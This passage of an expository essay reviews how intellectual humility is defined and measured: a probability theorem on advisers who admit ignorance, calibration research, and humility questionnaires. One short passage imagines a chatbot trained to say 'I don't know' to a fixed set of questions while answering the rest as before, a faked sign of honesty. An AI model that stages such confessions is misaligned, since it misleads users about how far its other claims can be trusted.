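0.60 × 0.3² + 0.10 × 0.4² + 0.15 × 0.7² + 0.15 × 0.6² ≈ 0.198

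This is lower than 0.21, so he has a reason to want advice but not to switch to any particular number.

### Why admitting ignorance makes people more believable

Skipper is interested in how to choose advisers. His slogan is that people worth trusting admit to what they don't know, and he turns it into a claim about probability. Let Tp mean that an adviser states outright that p is true, and Hq that he admits to not knowing whether q is true. The claim is then

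P(p | Tp and Hq) > P(p | Tp)

The probabilities are those of the person taking the advice. Suppose a reporter at a press conference asks a foreign minister whether a certain country has weapons of mass destruction, and she says she doesn't know enough to answer. The reporter then asks whether a policy would have a certain effect, and she says it would. Skipper thinks her first answer is a reason to put slightly more trust in the second.

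He proves that the inequality holds whenever three conditions do:

- **C1:** P(Tp | not-p and Hq) < P(Tp | not-p). If p is false, an adviser who has admitted ignorance of q is less likely than advisers in general to assert it.
- **C2:** P(p | Hq) ≥ P(p). The admission isn't itself evidence against p.
- **C3:** P(Tp | Hq) ≥ P(Tp). The admission doesn't make the adviser less likely to assert p.

Suppose that p starts with a probability of 0.5, and that advisers in general assert it with a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. When one of them asserts it, the probability of p rises to

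(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67

For advisers who have admitted ignorance of q, let the two figures be 0.9 and 0.3:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75

C1 holds because 0.3 is less than 0.4. C2 holds if the admission has no bearing on p, and C3 holds because both kinds of adviser assert p with a probability of 0.6. The theorem works because the probability that an assertion is false equals

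P(Tp | not-p and Hq) × P(not-p | Hq) / P(Tp | Hq)

C1 makes the first term smaller than it is in the same formula for advisers in general, C2 ensures that the second term is no larger, and C3 ensures that the denominator is no smaller. Here the probability of a false assertion falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

Skipper thinks the conditions usually hold but gives cases where each fails. An enthusiast for nineteenth-century technology might readily admit he doesn't know who the president of Switzerland is, but bluff about who invented the light bulb because he would be ashamed not to know (C1). A friend's ignorance of q can be evidence against p, if somebody would have told her q had p been true (C2). If someone admits she doesn't know the capital of Italy and tells you that Paris is the capital of France, the admission should make you trust her less, because people who know one capital nearly always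 know the other (C3).

The theorem doesn't establish how much more to trust the humble adviser, and it covers only outright assertions. "I believe she'll make it, but I might be wrong" gives a listener less reason to expect her to make it than "she'll make it" does. Hedging a claim therefore has a different effect from admitting ignorance about something else.

Advisers who know the rule could also exploit it. A consultant who has read Skipper could begin each meeting by confessing ignorance of some trivial matter and then bluff as usual. His clients could then learn nothing from the confession about how often he asserts falsehoods, so C1 would fail and their credence should stay at 0.67. The same would be true of a chatbot whose developers had trained it to answer "I don't know" to a fixed list of questions without changing how it answers others.

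### What anyone could compute

Elga's quantity, the probability of failing to converge, is the least promising for measurement. It is zero for anyone who accepts countable additivity, so it can't distinguish between them. A programmer could work it out from the design of a Bayesian machine without running any tests. Real people have no credences about endless sequences as such, and even if they did, no finite experiment could show whether their opinions had converged.

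Researchers could estimate Skipper's probabilities by asking a language model thousands of pairs of questions with known answers, then comparing how often it asserts falsehoods after admitting ignorance with how often it does so overall. They could do the same with human forecasters, given enough records. But this would measure how much evidence an admission of ignorance provides about an adviser's other claims. An adviser who never asserts anything false gains no credibility by admitting ignorance, however readily she does so, because her assertions are already as credible as they can be.

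Researchers can easily ask people for the number that Dorst's definition calls for, but it is hard to check. A researcher can ask Mary for her credence about the spoons and then ask how sure she is that this is the right credence. The researcher usually has no answer key for the second question, but does have one for puzzles that supply all the probabilities, such as the calculation above that gives 0.67. One person might answer 0.8 and be certain of it, while another answers 0.8 and says there is an even chance that she is wrong. Over many such puzzles, the researcher could test whether people's doubts about their own reasoning are calibrated. This would be a reasonable measure of modesty in Dorst's sense, but only for the unusual problems that supply all the probabilities.

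There is no answer key for the credence that the evidence supports, so machine-learning researchers ask instead how far a prediction may be from the true probability of the outcome. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) calls this gap "epistemic uncertainty" and describes a popular way to represent it, the second-order prediction, which spreads probability over the possible probabilities. For example, a system might give each of two coins a 50 per cent chance of landing heads after seeing thousands of tosses of one and none of the other. Its second-order prediction should be narrow for the familiar coin and wide for the new one, a difference that an ordinary calibration score can't detect.

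Training a system to report this spread honestly is difficult. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* examines whether any penalty could make honesty the best strategy for second-order predictions, as proper scoring rules do for ordinary ones. Suppose one system is sure that a coin is fair and another has no idea about its bias. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so under any penalty based on the report and the result of a single toss, they expect the same penalty for the same report. A rule that made a narrow spread the only best report for the first system would therefore make it the only best report for the second, even though the second system's honest report would be a wide spread.

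Repeated observations make it possible to check the spread. Suppose a system describes a hundred coins in the same way, giving each a 50 per cent chance of heads, and each coin is tossed twice. If all the coins are fair, on average 25 will land heads both times. If half have a 20 per cent chance of heads and half have an 80 per cent chance, the average is 100 × (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 34. As proportions, the difference is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, which equals the variance of the coins' true probabilities. In the second case, a system that reported a variance of 0.09 would have been right about how far its figure of 50 per cent might be from the truth.

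Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues study this kind of comparison in *The Minimax Rate of Second-Order Calibration* (2026). Their second-order calibration error measures whether the uncertainty a system reports matches the variance of the true probabilities among the cases it treats alike. They find that halving the margin of error in estimating it may take sixteen times as much data if the cases are sorted into groups, but that about four times as much is enough with their method. Arthur Hoarau's *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the "expected epistemic calibration error". According to Pulse Augur, a site that summarises new research, this measure tests whether the reported uncertainty reflects how far a model's predictions are spread around the true values, and experiments show that it can distinguish between methods of estimating uncertainty.

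These scores are probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how well people or AI systems know how well founded their own probabilities are. But they are informative mainly when outcomes are a matter of chance, such as coin tosses or the weather. If someone asks a chatbot who wrote a certain book, the true probability of each answer is either 0 or 1. If the chatbot gives 80 per cent to each of a set of such answers, and 80 per cent of them are right, the variance of the true probabilities must be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This second-order figure follows from the ordinary credence, so a chatbot that reports it correctly has shown no further knowledge of its own limits.

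## The view that a short definition and a questionnaire are enough

Most psychologists who study intellectual humility use questionnaires rather than asking people for probabilities. They ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and add up the answers. This takes a few minutes and needs no answer key, so it works for politics and religion, where people disagree about the answers. *Clarifying the content of intellectual humility*, a systematic review of the empirical research, found 18 definitions and 20 measures, 16 of which were questionnaires. With so many definitions in use, some psychologists would rather agree on a short one and get on with measuring.

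### Defining humility by its core

Leary (2018), in *The Psychology of Intellectual Humility*, argues that most definitions share the idea that a humble person recognises that her beliefs might be wrong. Some add that she appreciates other people's intellectual strengths, reacts calmly to disagreement or enjoys learning. Leary thinks these traits often accompany humility but aren't part of it.

One reason for leaving them out is that they obscure the point on which nearly all researchers agree. They also make scores ambiguous. Suppose a man averages 5 out of 5 on the statements about recognising that he may be wrong and 1 on those about appreciating other people's strengths, while a woman averages 1 and 5. Both score 3 overall, although they differ greatly on both traits.

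Leary's remaining reason is that a broad definition makes some findings circular. If a questionnaire includes statements about respecting others, its scores will correlate with respect even if recognising one's fallibility is unrelated to respect. For example, if the total score is the sum of these two traits, and they are uncorrelated and vary equally from person to person, the total will have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with respect. That is very high for personality research. According to Leary, several published findings about humility partly reflect this kind of overlap.

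The argument about circularity is convincing. The argument about ambiguous scores is weaker, because it applies to adding everything into one total, and a researcher could report the two scores separately.

Leary's definition requires a little more than "recognising that one may be wrong". It also requires appropriate attention to the limits of one's evidence and of one's ability to obtain and evaluate information. This excludes people who doubt their beliefs only because they lack confidence. A student who thinks her answer is probably wrong because she always thinks so isn't humble on this definition, but one who doubts it because she has read only one side of the debate may be. The added requirement sounds like the ownership view, which was proposed by four philosophers in the group that wrote the definition.

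The General Intellectual Humility Scale, which Leary and several colleagues published in 2017, has only six statements. Its developers tried 23 on 300 people and kept six that went together well and covered the definition. Two of the six are close to things Leary wants to keep out of the definition. Seeing value in opinions that differ from one's own is close to appreciating other people, and liking to find out things that conflict with what one thinks is close to enjoying learning.

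In other respects, the scale covers less than the definition. Its statements are about a person's beliefs in general, while the definition is about a particular belief. Someone can sincerely accept that some of her beliefs are wrong and still refuse to consider that any belief that comes up might be one of them. The scale also doesn't measure why a person doubts herself, so the student who always thinks she is wrong could get a very high score.

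The developers tried to include statements that an arrogant person would agree with, such as "I am rarely wrong". Answers to these didn't correlate well enough with answers to the rest, and the developers concluded that they reflected other things, such as stubbornness or defensiveness. That may be right, but agreeing with any of the six statements now counts as humility, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will look humble.

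### How a scale is built

Alfano and colleagues instead assumed that humility has several parts and that a scale should cover them. They collected definitions from philosophers and psychologists and wrote or adapted 52 statements. They included any statement that fitted at least one definition, even if another definition would exclude it. People rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Some statements described humility and others its opposite, to allow for people who agree with everything. The researchers also avoided wording that amounted to asking people whether they were humble, since a humble person might not say so.

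They invited 5,000 students at an American university, and 442 took part. They then used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits, or factors, that could explain why people who agree with one statement tend to agree or disagree with certain others. A statement's "loading" measures how strongly it is related to a factor, from −1 to 1. If two statements depend on the same factor and have nothing else in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. For example, in a later sample "I like to be the smartest person in the room" had a loading of −0.77 on a factor called modesty, and a statement about wanting people to know that one is unusually intelligent had a loading of −0.68. The expected correlation is (−0.77) × (−0.68) ≈ 0.52.

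The mathematics didn't settle how many factors there were. A standard test suggested seven, but the researchers found eight easier to interpret. With seven, curiosity merged with open-mindedness, and they thought a person could be both determined to learn and arrogant. They also had to name the factors, which they compared to T. S. Eliot's difficult matter of naming cats. They kept four as central to humility:

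- **Open-mindedness**, as opposed to arrogance, is acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge, especially compared with other people's, and wanting to learn regardless of status.
- **Modesty**, as opposed to vanity, is caring little about one's intellectual reputation.
- **Corrigibility**, as opposed to fragility, is staying calm when somebody corrects one's mistakes.
- **Engagement**, as opposed to boredom, is wanting to look into unfamiliar ideas.

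They dropped curiosity, feeling special for knowing things, manipulating people to get information, and taking credit for other people's ideas. They had some statistical support for this, since the four central factors tended to correlate more with each other than with the rest. But they also relied on their own answer to the philosophical question of what humility is.

Next they tested the structure on new people with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the correlations in the data. One common index of fit runs from 0 to 1, and researchers look for at least 0.95, or 0.90 on a more lenient standard. With 465 online workers, the four factors reached 0.90 after the researchers removed statements that fitted badly. In a new sample of 1,185 people the index fell to 0.84, and further changes raised it only to 0.85, although two other indices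 were acceptable. The four dimensions are a reasonable summary of how people answer, but probably not the only reasonable one. The final version of the questionnaire has 22 statements.

Researchers also want to know whether the statements on a scale hang together, which they call internal consistency. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it depends only on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

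α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alfano and colleagues assessed reliability by another method, but the loadings they give for the five modesty statements imply an average correlation of about 0.44. Alpha would then be

(5 × 0.44) / (1 + 4 × 0.44) ≈ 0.80

Many psychologists regard a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7 as acceptable. But alpha rises with the number of statements as well as with the correlation between them. If the average correlation is only 0.2, six statements give an alpha of 0.60 and 22 give 0.85, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if its statements have little in common. Asking the same question repeatedly also raises alpha. Alfano and colleagues suspected something like this had happened with their "uniqueness" factor, because all three of its statements contained the phrase "feel special".

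The method they used instead, item response theory, estimates how likely a person with a given amount of a trait is to choose each answer. It showed that the open-mindedness statements are best at separating people at the lower end. Someone slightly below average in open-mindedness, for instance, already has an even chance of giving the humblest available answer to the statement that "only wimps" admit mistakes, which is to strongly disagree. Statements like this can identify arrogant people but are not much use for telling humble people from very humble ones, let alone from servile ones.

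In the last step, validation, the researchers wrote down which correlations they expected, then gave 980 people their scale along with several established ones. All the predicted correlations were in the expected direction. For example, modesty correlated −0.40 with narcissism, and corrigibility correlated 0.41 with emotional resilience. But some correlations they had not predicted were just as large, and corrigibility correlated even more strongly with agreeableness (0.51).

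To test whether the scale only measures familiar personality traits under new names, researchers looked at over-claiming, which is claiming to have heard of things that don't exist. Six broad personality traits together explained 5 per cent of the differences between people in over-claiming, and open-mindedness explained a further 3 per cent. This is evidence that the scale measures something beyond those traits, though not very much.

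A German version, which 579 people in Zurich completed, had a similar structure overall. But one statement, about feeling no shame in learning from someone who knows more, was almost unrelated to open-mindedness in German. Its loading on that trait was 0.07, compared with 0.63 in the final English version.

### What four questionnaires count as humility

Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse (2016), in *Intellectual Humility Scale*, also wanted a broad measure. Their Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale has 22 statements in four subscales: independence of intellect and ego, openness to revising one's viewpoint, respect for others' viewpoints, and lack of intellectual overconfidence. People score higher the more they disagree with the statement "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas". On the accuracy view, this statement is a poor test for an expert, because a true answer would lower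 the expert's score.

The scale's name is also a little misleading. When researchers analysed what the four subscales had in common, respect for others' viewpoints had a loading of 0.99 on the shared factor. That factor is therefore almost entirely respect, which Leary wants to leave out of the definition. Lack of overconfidence, the subscale closest to the core of that definition, had the lowest loading, at 0.26.

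In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues object that the earlier scales treat humility mainly as the absence of arrogance. Their Limitations-Owning Intellectual Humility Scale (2018) is based on the ownership view. A team of philosophers and psychologists wrote 64 statements, 37 about owning one's limitations, 12 about love of learning and 15 about discomfort with one's limitations. After testing them on 386 people, the researchers kept four of each kind. The scale's alpha was 0.86, and when 322 people retook the test five months later, their two scores correlated at 0.75.

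The scale has no separate scores for arrogance and servility. Arrogant people should lose points on the statements about owning limitations, and servile people on the ones about discomfort, such as focusing too much on one's weaknesses. This is a clever way to measure a mean between two vices on a scale where higher is always better, but the total can't show which vice a person has. For example, a servile student might average 8 out of 9 for owning her limitations, 2 for being comfortable with them and 8 for love of learning, while an arrogant one averages 2, 8 and 8. Both average 6 overall, so a researcher has to look at the subscales to tell them apart.

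The scoring of the discomfort statements is also a problem. Haggard and colleagues call this part "appropriate discomfort", but people get the most points for having no discomfort. On the ownership view, a humble person feels some regret about her limitations, yet the philosopher who laughs off his loose arguments could get full marks.

| Scale | Statements | What raises the score | One statement |
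|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6 | Accepting that one may be wrong; openness to new evidence and other opinions | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" |
| Comprehensive | 22 | Respect for other views; willingness to revise one's own; separating ego from intellect; lack of overconfidence | "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" (reversed) |
| Alfano and colleagues | 22 | Open-mindedness; low concern for reputation; taking correction calmly; interest in unfamiliar ideas | "I like to be the smartest person in the room" (reversed) |
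| Limitations-owning | 12 | Admitting limitations; not being troubled by them; love of learning | "I feel comfortable admitting my intellectual limitations" |

The four scales differ on points that matter to the philosophers. Alfano and colleagues removed curiosity because they considered it a separate trait from humility, while love of learning makes up a third of the limitations-owning score. Only the scale by Alfano and colleagues has a separate part for low concern with one's intellectual reputation, so an ambitious person who readily admits mistakes would lose many points for ambition only on that scale. The servile student who hardly speaks in class could do very well on the general scale but should do badly on the discomfort part of the limitations-owning scale.

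### Whether unlikely cases matter

Philosophers reply that a definition has to state what humility is, and that what it correlates with is a different question. Battaly, Whitcomb and colleagues (2019), in *Response*, explain this with Plato's argument that knowledge is not the same as true belief. Suppose a man believes, purely out of racial prejudice, that his Latino neighbour is undocumented. Even if he happens to be right, he doesn't know it. Knowledge and true belief usually go together, but one possible case like this, however unusual, is enough to show that they are different.

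Leary and the philosophers agree that a definition shouldn't include mere correlates, but they disagree about how to recognise one. Leary excludes respect and calmness partly because they don't correlate strongly enough with the core of humility. For a philosopher, the strength of a correlation can't settle whether a trait belongs in the definition. A standard example is that practically every animal with a heart also has kidneys, yet having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. Similarly, even if every humble person were respectful, respect might be only a result of humility rather than part of it.

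The same method causes trouble for the thin definition. The sneering man who pronounces on current affairs and the student who doesn't care that he can't construct an essay both recognise very well that they may be wrong, but neither is humble on the ownership view. Leary could answer that they aren't *appropriately* attentive to their limitations, but then the definition depends mostly on what counts as appropriate, and the six statements don't measure that.

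Psychologists can answer that a measure, unlike a definition, only has to track the trait well enough among the people they study. A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury, which isn't what temperature is, and it stops working at about −39 °C, when mercury freezes, but neither limitation matters to a nurse. Similarly, if one person in a thousand recognises his fallibility but sneers at everyone, such people will hardly affect a study's results. Leary writes that the usefulness of a measure "lies in its demonstrated validity". A speaker in a video from Biola University says of humility in general that philosophers will be debating its definition "for millennia", while psychologists look for enough consensus to measure something.

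This is a good answer for many purposes. A researcher can test whether people become more open to opposing views after a debating course without first deciding about the sneering man. But it depends on two conditions.

One requirement is an independent way to check the measure. Physicists can compare a mercury thermometer with thermometers that work on different principles, whereas psychologists have mostly compared humility questionnaires with other questionnaires. (Whether scores match what people do is a separate question.) In an early study of the general scale, scores correlated 0.37 with people's ratings of their own intellectual humility and 0.43 with ratings of their own open-mindedness. The difference is small, but these figures give no more reason to name the scale after intellectual humility than after open-mindedness.

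The other condition is that people like the philosopher's greedy manager must remain rare. Haggard and colleagues quote a senior vice president at Google who said in 2014 that the company wanted people who argue fiercely and then change their minds when they learn a new fact. If employers began to use a humility questionnaire to find such people, applicants would soon learn the right answers, and people like the greedy manager would make up a large part of the sample. Language models are not among the populations tested, so a correlation among American adults is no reason to trust a model's score on the same statements.

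### When scales with one name measure different things

Even in ordinary populations, the scales don't agree very closely. Haggard and colleagues gave four of them to 612 American adults: the general, comprehensive and limitations-owning scales, and an unpublished one from Biola University. The general and comprehensive scales correlated 0.67. The correlation between the general and limitations-owning scales is 0.43 in their text but 0.35 in their tables. If scores follow a bell curve, either figure means that only about a quarter of the people in the top tenth on one scale would be in the top tenth on the other, compared with a tenth if the scales were unrelated.

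Haggard and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that a single factor underlay all four scales, and concluded that they measure the same construct. But the loadings ranged from 0.95 for the comprehensive scale to 0.59 for their own. Squaring a loading gives the share of a scale's variation that the common factor explains, which is about 91 per cent for the comprehensive scale and 34 per cent for theirs. So the common factor is close to whatever the comprehensive scale measures, which may be mainly respect for other people's viewpoints.

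The discomfort part of the limitations-owning scale had almost no correlation with the general scale (below 0.1), as one would expect if the discomfort part measures servility and the general scale doesn't. The low correlation also means that the two scales can lead to different conclusions about the same question, such as whether humble people are assertive. The limitations-owning scale correlated 0.43 with assertiveness and 0.41 with authentic pride, a healthy satisfaction with oneself, while the other three scales had no noticeable correlation with either. A researcher using the limitations-owning scale would report that humble people stand up for themselves, while a researcher using another scale would report that humility is unrelated to assertiveness, and both could be right about what they measured.

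Beautiful Minds' *What's the Best Measure of Intellectual Humility?*, a newsletter article, describes a more recent attempt to combine the existing measures. Ten studies with nearly 5,000 participants produced a "Collected Intergroup Intellectual Humility Scale" with five dimensions: open-mindedness, willingness to criticise one's own group, a sense of intellectual superiority, arrogance and defensiveness. Statements from the older scales fall under different dimensions. One from the general scale is under open-mindedness, the comprehensive scale's statement about having better ideas is under arrogance, and one of the limitations-owning statements about discomfort is under defensiveness. This suggests that the older scales were partly measuring separate traits, and pooling their statements doesn't establish which of those traits is humility.

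The choice of scale can also affect politically sensitive findings. Leary reports that political affiliation has no consistent correlation with intellectual humility, and that people with extreme views on either side tend to score lower than moderates. According to Beautiful Minds, studies using the new scale found that conservatives were consistently more arrogant and less open-minded than liberals and moderates. The samples differed, so the scale may not be the whole explanation. But four of the new scale's five statements about arrogance compare the person's own group with other groups, for example by saying its members are smarter, and the general scale has no such statements. Someone who reads only that "intellectual humility" is or isn't related to politics can't tell whether the researchers asked about these group comparisons.

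## Whether people's reports of their own humility can be trusted

Humility questionnaires all ask people to describe themselves, so their scores could agree with each other and still be wrong. To check the scores, researchers have to compare them with something else, such as how people behave in an argument, what their colleagues think of them, or how well their confidence matches the accuracy of their answers.

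### Why an arrogant person might score well

One worry about self-reports is that calling oneself very humble seems immodest. If someone strongly agrees that she is an exceptionally humble thinker, her answer is a reason to doubt it, and a humble person might rate herself too low. This is a problem for direct questions about humility, but the better questionnaires have questions about narrower things. For example, a person can agree that her beliefs may be wrong without boasting.

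The worry that people can't report limitations they haven't noticed is much harder to get round. *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale* (Westbrook, 2021) describes the concern that people low in humility may not know how low they are. Suppose two colleagues each make ten mistakes in a month. The first notices eight of hers and admits six, so as far as she can tell, she admits 75 per cent of her mistakes. The second notices two and admits both, so he sincerely reports admitting all his mistakes. In fact, she admitted 60 per cent of her ten mistakes and he admitted 20 per cent of his.

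*Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "humility paradox" and suggests that the people with the highest scores may be the least humble. If that were generally true, scores would correlate negatively with good independent measures of humility. A weaker possibility is that some arrogant people overrate their humility and others don't, which would only add error to the scores and leave the correlations positive but small. Most results so far are positive or close to zero, which fits the weaker possibility better.

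### Conduct in a debate

*Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* (Hanel, Roy and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison between self-reports and behaviour. The researchers recorded 303 people, mostly students, in 116 group discussions at an English university. Participants first filled in the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale. Some groups then wrote about their most important personal value, which psychologists call self-affirmation, while the others wrote about drinks they liked or disliked. Everyone watched a presentation of eight arguments for keeping tuition fees at £9,250 a year, and each group had 15 minutes to agree on the strongest and weakest. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and resisted whatever the others seemed to be settling on.

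Linguists who didn't know which writing task a person had done then coded what everyone said. The researchers combined the codes into a score:

humility = qualified engagement − boosted conviction − servility

Qualified engagement covers responses such as "okay but", and boosted conviction covers words such as "obviously" and "always". Servility is the amount of bare "yes" and "yeah" divided by one plus the amount of everything else in the formula.

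The score had practically no relation to any part of the questionnaire. Its correlation was 0.03 with independence of intellect and ego, 0 with openness to revising one's viewpoint, −0.07 with respect for others' viewpoints and 0.05 with lack of overconfidence. With nearly 300 people, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.12.

How much this counts against the questionnaire depends on how good the coding is. It is certainly reliable, since two further raters coded 81 of the participants and their agreement with the first team ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But their agreement shows only that the raters heard the same things. The published formula doesn't adjust for how much a person talks. Someone with 6 qualified responses, 4 boosted statements and 11 bare "yeah"s would score 6 − 4 − 11/11 = 1. If she talked twice as much in exactly the same way, she would score 12 −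 8 − 22/21, or about 3. The researchers had also planned to include dominance, meaning how much a speaker interrupts and holds the floor, but changed their approach because it was difficult to code.

Self-affirmation raised the average score from −3.8 to −1.6, which is some evidence that the score measures something real, although the effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the score was almost unrelated to agreeableness, openness and extraversion, so the questionnaire wasn't alone in failing to predict it. The linguists on the team were not surprised. They think people perform when they speak, and that someone who knows she is open to other views may see little need to act humble. If they are right, this kind of coding measures a style of conversation, which people may or may not adopt whether or not they are intellectually humble.

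### What colleagues see

Colleagues' ratings don't agree well with self-ratings either, though colleagues have watched a person for longer than 15 minutes and ought to be a better check. Hanel et al. cite evidence that agreement is very low even among students who have worked on projects together. Alfano et al. did report adequate agreement between people's self-ratings and their informants' ratings, so agreement may depend on the scale and on who does the rating.

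In *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance*, Meagher, Latendresse and Rowatt (2015) compared students' views of themselves with their group's shared view of them. According to a press release on Newswise, team members gave better evaluations to people they saw as humble and willing to learn. But students who rated themselves as more arrogant generally did better academically, especially on individual coursework. A different set of studies, described in PsyPost's *Intellectually humble people tend to possess more knowledge, study finds*, similarly found that college students with higher humility scores had slightly lower grades.

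One explanation is that some of these students were just being accurate. A student who usually gets the best marks in her class loses points for saying so, just as the expert does for truthfully rating her own ideas above other people's.

Cardiff University's *Am I Humble?*, a researcher's account of several studies, attributes the disagreement to people and their peers relying on different information. People who think of themselves as humble tend to be open to new experiences. Peers seem to go more by how agreeable a person is, probably because they can see whether she is pleasant to argue with but not whether she later reconsiders her view. So we can't tell from low agreement who is wrong, and a humble but prickly person may well know herself better than her colleagues do.

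*Are intellectually humble people aware of their reputation?* argues that if humility is an accurate sense of one's limitations and strengths, humble people should know how humble they seem to others. This suggests asking each person both how humble she is and how humble her colleagues would say she is. If her second answer matches her colleagues' ratings, she has shown some self-knowledge, even if her first answer doesn't match them.

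### What the scores do predict

Questionnaire results agree better with tests that have right answers. Over-claiming tests, which ask people about things that don't exist, are the closest to the case of Mary and the book, and scores on the open-mindedness part of the scale by Alfano and colleagues help predict how people do on them. PsyPost reports that people who scored higher on a broad humility scale were better at telling real concepts from fictitious ones. However, an earlier study in the same series found that humbler people did no better or worse on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning.

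Several of these findings concern knowledge or memory rather than knowing one's limits. In *Knowing what you know*, people filled in the General Intellectual Humility Scale and took a memory test in which they said whether they had seen items before. Those who scored higher on the scale were better at telling old items from new ones. The measure of this, d′, reflects how good someone's memory is, not how well they can judge it. Higher scorers were also no more cautious about saying "old".

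*Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability* comes closer to what the accuracy view requires. In this study, 999 Americans read summaries of made-up research on renewable energy, chose between two interpretations of each, and said how confident they were. People with higher humility scores chose the right interpretation more often. Their confidence also better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater accuracy. *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight* (Prike, Holloway and Ecker, 2024) reports much the same for true and false headlines. In *The humble estimate*, Teo, Lim and Tong (2023) asked 258 people to estimate their performance on a logic task and 214 to estimate theirs on an English fluency test. In both studies people overestimated how well they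 had done, and humbler people's estimates were more accurate, though the researchers studied humility in general.

Humbler people in the renewable-energy study were no less confident overall. They could still have been less overconfident, because people can become better calibrated by knowing more, without lowering their confidence. For example, if two people are both 80 per cent confident on average, and one gets 75 per cent right while the other gets 65, the first has a calibration gap of 5 points and the second a gap of 15.

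The scales have not predicted self-knowledge in every study. Rudnev and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Costello, Newton, Lin and Pennycook titled *Intellectual humility questionnaires fail to predict metacognitive skill*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this work has raised doubts about what self-report measures assess. The renewable-energy study also describes earlier results as inconsistent. Counting papers cannot settle the question because the studies differ in their questionnaires, topics and measures of self-knowledge. The positive results are good evidence that some scales predict resolution on some tasks, but not that humility questionnaires in general measure it.

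The evidence on misinformation is also mixed. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish students to respond to nine statements about humility towards their own health beliefs. Each student then read one of three dialogues, written by the language model GPT-4, in which an AI assistant gives advice about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one contained dubious claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one made fantastical claims about muscles producing electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways. The correlation between humility and how credible students found the advice was −0.04 for the accurate dialogue, −0.39 for the dubious one and −0.46 for the fantastical one.

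Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility works as a selective filter, making people more sceptical of bad information but not of good information. This conclusion is much firmer than the data allow, because there were only 33 students per dialogue. The plausible range is −0.38 to 0.31 for the first correlation and −0.69 to −0.14 for the last. A standard test of the difference between them gives z ≈ 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. So humility may well make people more sceptical of AI-written advice in general. The scale was also poor at distinguishing humble students from very humble ones, because over 70 per cent of the students chose the highest answer for two of the statements.

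Even where humility affects what people read, it may not change their minds. Gollwitzer (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, studied people with false beliefs about the risks of vaccines or about fraud in the 2020 American election. Those with higher humility scores looked at more information against their belief, and people who looked at more of it were more likely to move away from the belief. But humility scores did not directly predict who moved away from it. Psychologists often define intellectual humility partly as willingness to revise one's views, so one would expect a stronger link.

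### Trait or situation

People's scores on the limitations-owning scale were fairly stable over five months, which *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* takes as some evidence that humility is a stable character trait. But people could equally have a stable opinion of themselves while their behaviour varies a great deal.

Rudnev and colleagues tried to measure the variation by asking about particular events. Each person recalled three recent differences of opinion: one of their choice, one in which they turned out to be wrong, and one in which they turned out to be right. They answered six questions about each, such as whether they had listened carefully to the other person. They first answered yes or no and, if yes, then said how much. The researchers developed this format with 30 villagers in Honduras, who found numerical scales difficult and hypothetical situations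 harder to think about than real ones. They used it with two online samples in the United States, one in English and one in Spanish, and with 2,567 people in 136 Honduran villages.

Differences between people accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the English-speaking sample, 19 per cent in the Spanish-speaking one and 44 per cent in Honduras. The remaining 74, 81 and 56 per cent was variation within the same person from one disagreement to another. The paper's summary gives this range as 74 to 81 per cent, which leaves out Honduras. The American figures deserve some caution because the researchers discarded about half of the online responses, which appeared to come from bots or careless participants. But in all three samples, a person's humility in one disagreement only weakly predicted their humility in another, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.32.

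Some of the variation was predictable. People reported more humility when they had been wrong than when they had been right, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation in the American samples and 0.1 in Honduras. They also reported more of it towards people of higher status. Honduran women at first appeared less humble than men, but they had more often recalled disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children. Once the researchers allowed for the other person's status, the difference was no longer significant. A questionnaire about people in general could not have revealed this. But people may listen carefully to a boss or a father because they have to, in which case the instrument is partly measuring deference.

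Rudnev and colleagues say their method helps overcome the humility paradox. It does seem to reduce self-flattery, since the scores were uncorrelated (−0.01) with a measure of how hard people try to make a good impression. It can't do much about people's blindness to their own behavior, because someone who wasn't listening may sincerely remember that he was. The scores also need a statistical correction for people who agree with every statement. Without it, Hondurans seemed equally humble whether they had been right or wrong.

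These figures do help with the commonest defence of the questionnaires, which is that a single act is a noisy sign of a trait. Hanel and colleagues make this point about their own study, and suggest that questionnaires might predict people's conduct better over many occasions. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, which shows how reliability grows as a scale gets longer, also works for occasions. If one occasion correlates at 0.25 with another, the average of 20 has a reliability of

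(20 × 0.25) / (1 + 19 × 0.25) ≈ 0.87

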